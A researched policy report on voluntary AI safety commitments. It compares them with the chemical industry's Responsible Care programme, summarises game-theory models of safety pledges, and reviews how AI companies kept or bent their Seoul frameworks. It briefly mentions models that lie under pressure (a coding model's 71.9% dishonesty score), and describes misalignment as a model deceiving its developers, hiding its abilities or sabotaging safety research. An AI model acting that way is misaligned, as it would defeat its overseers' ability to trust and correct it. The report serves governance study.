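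These changes had no measurable effect on pollution or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in the published version of *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after certification began with the change at other plants, and found no statistically significant difference. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, did the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities owned by 566 firms and found no significant effect.

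Companies may already have made the easy reductions in accidents. Li and colleagues found in their 2014 version that the programme as a whole had no significant effect on accidents between 1995 and 2010, which suggests that its early benefits had faded or that other companies had caught up. Companies had far more room to reduce pollution, so the lack of a measurable effect there is harder to excuse.

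The most likely explanation is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but did not hold it to any level of emissions. A heavily polluting plant could pass if its paperwork was in order. Emissions data had been public since the 1980s, so the lack of consequences for members who polluted mattered more than any lack of information. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview* still tells readers not to take the industry's word for its safety, and presents the audits as the reason to believe it.

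King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body. The institute twice passed its own findings about a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, for Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes face an outside threat and have impartial checks. Responsible Care added such checks, at least on paper, but still faced no such threat.

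### A model of pledges and penalties

Responsible Care never imposed a serious penalty on anyone, so its record cannot show what one would have done. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) explores that question with a mathematical game in which two developers race to dominate a market with AI.

In each round, two developers each choose to play safe or unsafe. Safe play moves a developer forward one step and subtracts c from its payoff, while unsafe play moves it s steps, where s is more than one, and subtracts nothing. The two share a small benefit b in every round, in proportion to their speeds. The first to complete W steps wins a large prize B, which they split if they finish together. A developer that wins by unsafe play risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

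The paper's main example sets c at 1, s at 1.5, b at 4, W at 100 and B at 10,000. With a 60% risk of disaster, a developer's average payoff per round is:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer plays unsafe | 61 | 31 |

If both developers play safe, they finish together after 100 rounds. Half the prize is worth 50 a round to each, and half the small benefit minus the cost of safety adds 1, for a total of 51. If only one plays unsafe, it finishes in two-thirds of the time, so the whole prize is worth 150 a round to it. Its larger share of the small benefit adds 2.4, but it has only a 40% chance of avoiding disaster, so its expected total falls from 152.4 to 61. Each developer does better by playing unsafe whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both played safe than if both played unsafe.

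Han and colleagues then let developers pledge to play safe. The pledge takes effect only if both developers make it. If one refuses, the developer that was willing to pledge plays unsafe, which avoids the 0.6 it would earn by playing safe against a rival that openly races. This response also gives the rival a reason to sign, since two developers that keep their pledges earn 51 each, while a refusal leaves both with 31.

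Without a penalty, the arrangement fails. A developer can sign the agreement to find a rival that will play safe, then play unsafe itself and receive a payoff of 61.

Suppose an institution slows the cheat by one step a round after its first unsafe move. The cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, so the honest signatory wins the race and the cheat gets only its share of the small benefit, at most about 1.3 a round. Keeping the pledge is still worth 51. In the deterrence condition, the gain from the breach is therefore 10 and the penalty is about 60.

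The paper also considers punishment by the rival, which is closer to how a non-binding code would have to work. Punishing the cheat slows the punisher as well. If the punisher loses 0.3 of a step, it continues at 0.7 against the cheat's 0.5 and still wins. If it loses a whole step, it stops while the cheat carries on, so few developers would want to punish. A signatory can also avoid losing speed by keeping its own promise and leaving the punishment to others.

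To see which behaviour spreads, Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever does best, with occasional experiments at random. With s at 1.5, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster:

- **Below about 33%**, developers that race openly without signing take over.
- **From 33% to somewhere short of 78%**, signatories that keep their pledges and punish cheats become the most common type.
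- **At higher risks**, developers play safe without signing, because unsafe play has become too dangerous to be worthwhile.

Pledges therefore spread in the middle range, where developers would gain from mutual restraint but would not restrain themselves alone. They spread most reliably when punishment does little harm to the punisher and a lot to the cheat. When punishment was inefficient, some cheats survived in the simulations.

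The "over-regulation" in the paper's title refers to the lowest range, where Han and colleagues consider risk-taking beneficial. A penalty on all unsafe play would suppress that risk-taking, whereas a penalty only for broken pledges would not affect developers that race without pledging. But their measure of benefit counts only developers' earnings, and in the model a disaster wipes out the reckless developer's winnings without harming the public. If the model included harm to bystanders, some of the racing it treats as beneficial would no longer count as beneficial.

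The word "voluntary" can also mislead. Developers in the model are free not to sign, but the paper calls the agreements binding and suggests securing them with legal contracts. Its results support agreements that developers join voluntarily but face a real penalty for breaking. Neither the White House commitments nor Responsible Care provided such a penalty.

### What the model leaves out

The model's largest gap is detection. In the model, every unsafe move by a signatory is visible in the next round, so the chance of detection, p, is effectively one. In the numerical example, if the institution either catches a cheat at the start of the race or never does, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds about one in six. This threshold is low only because a cheat who is caught loses the whole race. With a penalty a fifth as large, detection would have to be almost certain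 to deter cheating.

Checking a developer's claims also costs money. In *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), commentators must decide whether to pay for an investigation or risk giving users bad advice. If no commentator thinks an investigation is worth the money, users who rely on them may not hear about a breach.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study what happens when a breach is detected late. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The model includes no pledge or regulator. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and self-interest can hold them back. In between, either outcome can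 occur. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. AI companies do have unreleased models, so this model fits them better than Han and colleagues' game, in which detection is instant.

Adding a third developer causes a different problem. Han and colleagues' pledges are made in pairs, so a signatory never restrains itself for the benefit of a third party that has not signed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In its illustrative scenario, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe if the laboratories race. A common rule on how much computing power goes to research would stretch it to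 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. These figures follow from assumed inputs and are not forecasts, but the comparison with unilateral restraint is still useful. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

Gan's model also distinguishes promises about safety work from promises about speed. In the model, even if every laboratory devoted a quarter of its computing power to safety, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%, because each would still gain as much from getting ahead. Most of the risk could therefore remain even if every laboratory complied with a code that called for more safety research.

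Weak rules might even do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and another that adapts it for a particular use. Under some conditions, a low safety requirement for the second company leads the first to invest less, and the finished product is less safe than it would be with no rule. Well-chosen requirements can leave both companies better off, because each can count on the other to do its part. Developers would then have reason to ask for binding rules.

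People may also behave less calculatingly than the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a similar race in pairs, with a maximum risk of a setback of 10%, 60% or 90%. Raising that maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often participants played unsafe. They were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had, and falling behind tended to have the same effect. The researchers had not planned the analysis of opponents' moves. The game also included no pledges, so it does not test whether pledges work. The results do suggest that one visible breach could set off others even where the danger is great.

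All these results depend on winning the race being worth much more than losing it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that existing models focus on winner-takes-all contests, whereas several advanced AI systems might coexist. In the example above, the prize makes up nearly all the payoff from cheating. If second place were worth almost as much as first, a developer would have less reason to break its promise, and a milder penalty could be enough.

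### From chemicals to AI

The chemical studies were possible because fewer than one in ten firms in the sample had joined in 1990, which left many others for comparison. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observed in the early version of their paper that nearly all the firms in a concentrated industry tend to adopt a code at about the same time, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Researchers could still compare each AI company's conduct before and after it signed, but they would struggle to separate the code's effect from everything else that changed in those years.

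A code could be easier to enforce when it covers few companies, though its effect would be harder to measure. The nuclear industry's programme had fewer members than Responsible Care, which King and Lenox list among the possible reasons for its success. They also note that regulation had reduced competition between nuclear operators. AI developers are also few, but they don't have the advantage of reduced competition because they compete fiercely.

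Harm from AI is also much harder to count. The chemical researchers had yearly figures for each plant, which companies had to report by law, and an agreed way to compare the toxicity of different chemicals. No equivalent inventory exists for skipped safety tests or poorly guarded model weights. Serious accidents would be a poor substitute because they are rare. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had data on 304 accidents and still could not estimate the size of the effect precisely. If a few AI companies have had no catastrophes, the reason could be either care or luck.

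The lesson about incentives applies more easily to AI. Responsible Care seems to have helped where safety also saved companies money, and to have failed where it did not. An AI code without penalties is therefore likely to be least effective at getting companies to keep promises that protect the public rather than paying customers.

The chemical industry took about five years to go from deciding on outside audits to completing the first round, and researchers took another decade to establish that the audits had made no measurable difference. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a code that took as long to fix would leave many generations of models without effective checks.

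## The 2024 Seoul commitments: how companies kept or broke rules they wrote themselves

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to write safety rules for their own AI models, publish the rules and follow them. The British government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, published the agreement as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and added more signatories in February 2025.

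Nine of the 16 original signatories had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu AI from China, and Elon Musk's company xAI. Magic, Minimax, Nvidia and 01.AI have since joined, bringing the total to 20.

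### What the companies promised

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The policy database AGORA reproduces the full text, under which a framework should set out:

- the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, with examples and an explanation of how the company chose them
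- the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds
- what the company would do if a model reached a threshold, including, "in the extreme", not developing or deploying the model at all

The companies also promised to assess risks before deploying a model, to be open about how they carried out the commitments, and to explain how governments and other outsiders took part in their risk assessments. They reaffirmed nearly all of the White House commitments, including red-teaming and public reporting.

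The agreement left the most important decisions to the signatories. Each company set its own thresholds, consulting "trusted actors" such as its home government only "as appropriate", and judged whether its models had reached them. No outside body had to approve a company's framework or rule on whether the company had followed it. The commitments covered only models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, and a company could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information.

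Two clauses, however, made it easier to check whether companies kept their commitments. A footnote says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and any company that changed its approach had to explain its reasons publicly.

Even so, companies that write their own rules have a reason to avoid numerical limits, because outsiders could catch them exceeding one.

### Who published a framework

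The Paris deadline was easy to check because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a public list of the frameworks. A version of *Frontier AI Safety Policies* from soon after the summit lists 11 documents, one of them a draft. By December 2025 the number had risen to 12, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| Position in December 2025 | Signatories |
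|---|---|
| On METR's list soon after the Paris summit | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Draft in February 2025, full framework in August | xAI |
| Published after METR's early 2025 list | Nvidia |
| Related document that METR does not count as a framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing published | 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

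Publishing a framework did not necessarily fulfil the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, concluded that most of the original 16 companies had not fully met it. Its examples included Meta, which had published a framework, as well as Mistral and xAI.

The deadline probably did lead some companies to write frameworks. METR's first comparison of such policies, in August 2024, covered three. Six months later its list had 11, all from signatories, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers that had not signed, had published none. Some of this is a selection effect, since Anthropic had published its framework before the summit. But the cluster of new frameworks around the agreed date is better evidence of an effect than anything in the record of the White House commitments.

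The companies that published nothing provide a simple test of deterrence. Anyone could detect their breach, so the chance of detection, p, was close to one. Six still had no framework at least ten months after the deadline. No government or fellow signatory appears to have penalised any of the companies that published nothing, so the chance of a penalty, q, seems to have been close to zero.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

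*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria were grouped into four equally weighted areas. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one where it met the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than statements about what a company "may" do.

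The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A hypothetical company that copied the best-scoring text on every criterion from across the frameworks would score only 54%.

| Area | Median | Best existing text combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |
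| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, including audits and board oversight | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow long-established practices from banks and nuclear plants. Even the best existing texts are weak on setting limits, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the industry may not yet have good methods for doing so.

As with the White House scores, a low score does not prove misconduct, because the researchers chose a demanding standard and read only the frameworks. They scored Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%), but on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers what companies do, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

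The scores better show whether outsiders could tell if a company had broken its commitments. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". No company scored above 10% for numerical standards for a deployed model's safeguards, such as a limit on the share of bypass attempts that succeed. These results fall well short of the Seoul footnote, which called for thresholds that people could assess.

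Companies also varied in how well they kept the promise to halt. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and development in eight, but only six contained both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause. Cohere's framework contained neither condition, even though the Seoul text committed every signatory to halting both development and deployment in extreme cases.

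Companies usually kept the final decision for their own executives. OpenAI has an internal safety group that reviews the evidence, but the company's leadership can decide without the group. G42 committed to yearly outside audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic committed to a review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether they worked. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

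Two companies weakened their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but in the August version it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had illustrated a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. In its next version, it referred only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates" and replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

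The researchers found no clear justification for these changes. They acknowledge that a company may simplify its public text while improving what it does internally. But the Seoul commitments required signatories to explain changes in their approach, so weakening a framework without giving reasons is arguably a breach in itself.

### Google: a late report and an update without one

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and advertised it as beating rival models by "meaningful margins". It published no safety report, known as a model card, at the time, and the omission was easy to spot because anyone could use the model. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025), Nolan and Kahn of Fortune reported that Google had told them on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, the report had still not appeared.

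Google's main explanation was that the release was "experimental". Its head of product for Gemini said the company had tested the model for safety and would publish the results when the production version launched. But according to TIME, Google had by then offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

The first model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was short, and one AI governance expert called it "meager", according to Fortune. On 28 April Google added detailed test results, which showed significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. It also mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

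On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Its briefing, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, relies on two promises:

- **Assessing risks before deployment.** Google said it had run internal tests before the release. The promise to consider outside evaluations applied only "as appropriate", and PauseAI itself accused Google of violating only the spirit of this commitment.
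- **Explaining how outsiders such as governments were involved.** The case is stronger here. Google did not answer direct questions from Fortune about whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model, and its April reports did not mention the institute.

Google denied breaking any promise. It told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute and with outside testers including Apollo Research, but that the institute received it only after release. So the institute could not have warned Google about a problem before the public had access.

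Google could dispute that its safety report was late because the Seoul text set no deadline for such reports. A report published three weeks after a model's release is still public, although users have to do without it until then. The text also did not define deployment, so Google could argue that an experimental release should be treated differently. The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as beginning when the public can use a model, and to commit to a timetable for its reports. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), they also wanted Google to name the government agencies and other outsiders that had tested each model.

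Other signatories behaved similarly. OpenAI published its safety report for Deep Research, a tool that compiles reports from online sources, 22 days after launch. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many tests. That argument has some basis in the Seoul definition of frontier AI, but it means a company can widely release a capable model without a report as long as it has a stronger one.

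Google faced a second dispute in February 2026, this time over its own framework. It had committed to re-evaluate a model after an update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February, Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

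The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. According to the group's account in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said further evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

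That inference is plausible but unproven. A reasoning mode may score higher because it spends more computing time on each problem, so the jump in the score alone does not prove that the underlying model was new. If Google ran the extra evaluations, it may have kept its promise to evaluate, but outsiders could not check because Google had not published the results and its framework did not commit it to doing so. Even so, such a large increase in performance needed a clearer public explanation than Google gave.

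### xAI: a number it exceeded within a week

xAI met the Paris deadline only with a draft, which Gallagher describes as consisting largely of placeholders. The draft did contain specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and that the final framework left them out. xAI had not formally adopted the draft, so this was not a clear breach, but it does show how little a self-written threshold restrains a company that can delete it.

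The final version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), is dated 20 August. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the same date, more than a month after xAI released the model.

The new framework did set one clear limit. xAI would deploy a system only if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that measures how often a model lies under pressure. Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a model designed to write software, nearly 22 percentage points over the limit.

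Outsiders learned of this from xAI's model card. The AI Lab Watch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out the contradiction and quoted xAI's reasons for releasing the model anyway. xAI wrote that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in areas open to misuse. It also expected people to use the model for coding rather than as a general assistant, so the MASK result did not "currently pose serious concerns".

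Neither reason refutes the charge. The limit was a condition for deploying a system, and the passage that set it made no exception for coding models. A coding agent can also run programs and change files with little supervision, which could make dishonesty more dangerous than in a chatbot. xAI's best defence is that the framework's introduction describes its thresholds as ones the company "may utilize". But if "may" makes every limit optional, the framework doesn't commit xAI to any of them.

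The limit was poor. AI Lab Watch argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe, and a model that lies just under half the time would have passed. Exceeding the limit therefore may not have made the release much more dangerous, but it does show that xAI did not treat its own condition as binding, even in the first week.

xAI's next disputed score was on the permitted side. Gallagher reports a result of 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking and calls it an honesty rate, but it must be the dishonesty rate, because the leaderboard LLM Stats' *MASK* credits the model with 51%. The model therefore passed by about one percentage point. A company that chooses both the test and the limit can also train its models with that test in mind, though there is no evidence that xAI did so here.

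On 31 December 2025, xAI replaced the document with its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it wrote to comply with a new California law. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses a later model under that framework, with tests of cyberattack skills, harmful manipulation and knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction.

### OpenAI: what "High" required

OpenAI's framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. Once a model reaches "High" in an area such as cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before deploying the model. If the model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must have safeguards during development too.

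In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes it as the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI applied that classification without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less cautious, writing that the model "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

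OpenAI introduced several protections against misuse by people, including automated monitoring and a programme that gives vetted users access to advanced capabilities. The dispute was about misalignment, the danger that the model itself might deceive its developers, hide its abilities or sabotage safety research. The Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards against misalignment for any model rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. Gallagher notes that OpenAI acknowledges on page 29 of the system card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

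OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the report published with the model. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

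OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, because a model that can find security flaws but cannot pursue a plan for long has fewer ways to cause harm on its own. However, Gallagher reports that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. If the safeguards depend on a capability that OpenAI cannot reliably measure, the company can postpone them while it remains uncertain. OpenAI also advertised the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks" in its system card. That is not necessarily the same as long-range autonomy, but it makes a confident exemption harder to justify.

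The timing also weakens OpenAI's position. OpenAI announced its interpretation in the same report that justified releasing the model, when a stricter reading would have been expensive. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, because that party could have written it more clearly. No one had the authority to apply such a rule to OpenAI's framework, so the company's interpretation stood.

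In July 2026, five months after the first dispute, Fortune reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for models used at large scale inside the company. Outsiders still could not determine whether the safeguards were in place.

The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI, as a precaution, rated the model High without waiting for definitive evidence. Any company that rates its own models therefore has an incentive to delay or avoid a high rating. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's framework, has described strong pressure to conclude that a model lacks the capabilities that would trigger burdensome requirements, though he does not believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

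### What made breaches visible and deniable

Outsiders noticed all of these cases because they could compare a public promise with a public fact, such as a date, a score or a missing document. The companies could still contest most of the accusations because the promises left a key term undefined or were unclear about when they applied.

| Case | What outsiders could check | What the company could contest | What would have settled it |
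|---|---|---|---|
| No framework by the Paris summit | The date and METR's list | Very little | Already clear |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The dates of the release and the report | Whether "experimental" releases count, and when a report is due | A definition of deployment and a deadline |
| Deep Think | Google's published test score | Whether earlier evaluations covered the update | Publication of the new evaluations |
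| Grok Code Fast 1 | A score of 71.9% against a limit of 50% | Whether the limit was binding for a coding model | A statement of which models the limit covers |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's own "High" rating | Whether that rating was enough to require the safeguards | A ruling by an outside body |

Better drafting would have helped in most of these cases and taken little effort. Google, for example, could define deployment in a sentence. But companies cannot foresee every dispute, particularly when their models change so quickly, so even precise commitments need someone independent to interpret them. Abbott and colleagues judge how law-like a commitment is partly by its precision and by how much authority it delegates to third parties. The Seoul commitments gained some precision through the companies' frameworks but delegated almost no authority.

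An adjudicator would also have made reputational penalties more likely, since few customers will study OpenAI's framework to decide whether a watchdog's accusation is fair.

Even the clearest breaches seem to have done the companies little harm. The accusations brought critical press coverage, and Google also had to answer a letter from legislators. No one appears to have measured whether any of the companies lost customers, investors or staff as a result, so the damage to their reputations could be larger than it looks. But xAI released a model that exceeded its own limit within a week of publishing that limit, and six signatories never published a framework, which suggests that these companies did not fear the consequences. Britain's government had said it might require companies to share their safety tests, but TIME reported that the government had delayed its plans for regulation.

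The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with writing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. It still finds that the frameworks "have weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions. The timing suggests that the prospect of binding law improved the documents more than two years of public criticism did, although the companies may also have learned from experience.

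Outsiders depend heavily on what the companies choose to reveal. xAI published the score that exposed it, and OpenAI published the rating behind the accusation against it. An AI developer under a purely voluntary code can respond to criticism by publishing fewer numbers or setting looser limits, which the chemical companies could not do with their emissions. Unless critics treat a missing score as seriously as a bad one, they may push companies to disclose less.

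## Exceptions for competition: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

A company that writes its own safety rules can also write exceptions that excuse it from following them. One is the competitor exception, which lets a company relax its safeguards because a rival has gone ahead without comparable ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all made some of their precautions depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic's case is the best documented, because it began with what many readers took for an unconditional promise, and the person who led its withdrawal has explained the reasons at length.

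### What Anthropic promised and what it withdrew

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, that version matched capability levels with required safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

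Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended that commitment. It separates Anthropic's own plans, which the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, from recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations describe what Anthropic thinks would keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic promises to promote them, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

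| | Before version 3.0 | Under version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Anthropic pauses training and deployment | Anthropic must delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Safeguards for more dangerous future models | Requirements for Anthropic | Recommendations for the industry, with a weaker plan for Anthropic |
| Protections against helping novices make chemical or biological weapons | Required | Anthropic will maintain or improve them whatever rivals do |
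| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals |

The two sets of standards differ most for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model show that using or stealing it would not make even a team backed by a leading state much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep central logs of AI development, test the model's behaviour systematically and publish findings. It could do all of this and still release a model that fell short of its recommendation.

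Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, but none of the revisions restored the old promise to pause. According to Anthropic's version log, version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee Anthropic, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, requires the company to disclose when it has removed material from a public risk report.

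### Promises that depend on rivals

Version 3.0 replaces the general pause with narrower promises that depend on Anthropic's competitors. They apply mainly to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
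| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

None of these promises would make Anthropic wait in a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest, because Anthropic would have neither a clear lead nor careful competitors. The duty to delay also disappears if Anthropic cannot tell where its rivals stand, and Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack this information. A single careless or secretive company could therefore release Anthropic from the duty.

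Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting, defends this choice in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that the clauses are meant to signal intentions and cannot solve the coordination problem. A stricter rule would make Anthropic pause unless it had evidence that its rivals were being careful. But companies can see little of each other's unreleased models, so he fears such a rule could force a very damaging pause that nobody thought useful.

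The threshold for a highly capable model has also moved. In February, it was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year. Under the July revision, Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled and automation was a plausible cause. Steady progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic says it wants to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it admits has been hard to define. Its promises to delay may therefore take effect later than some readers of the February text expected.

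Anthropic must explain its decision if it uses its rivals' conduct to justify going ahead. Suppose it concludes that AI poses a high risk across the industry, but proceeds partly because its own models add little to that risk. Its risk report must then cover what it knows about its rivals' models and safeguards, how the comparison with them affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the July version requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the report.

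### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic's official argument is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In the policy, Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes had not yet arisen.

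Karnofsky adds that the old promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement. People at the company generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once models reached the next thresholds. Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defences in time without halting development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company, so he felt pressure to find that it had not.

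These judgements could be close. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a lower threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, which was a sensible response to the uncertainty.

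Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone of the danger. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, despite running a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects AI companies to spend a long time unable to prove either safety or danger. He argues that a company that paused under those conditions would look alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

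### Did the old promise deter anything?

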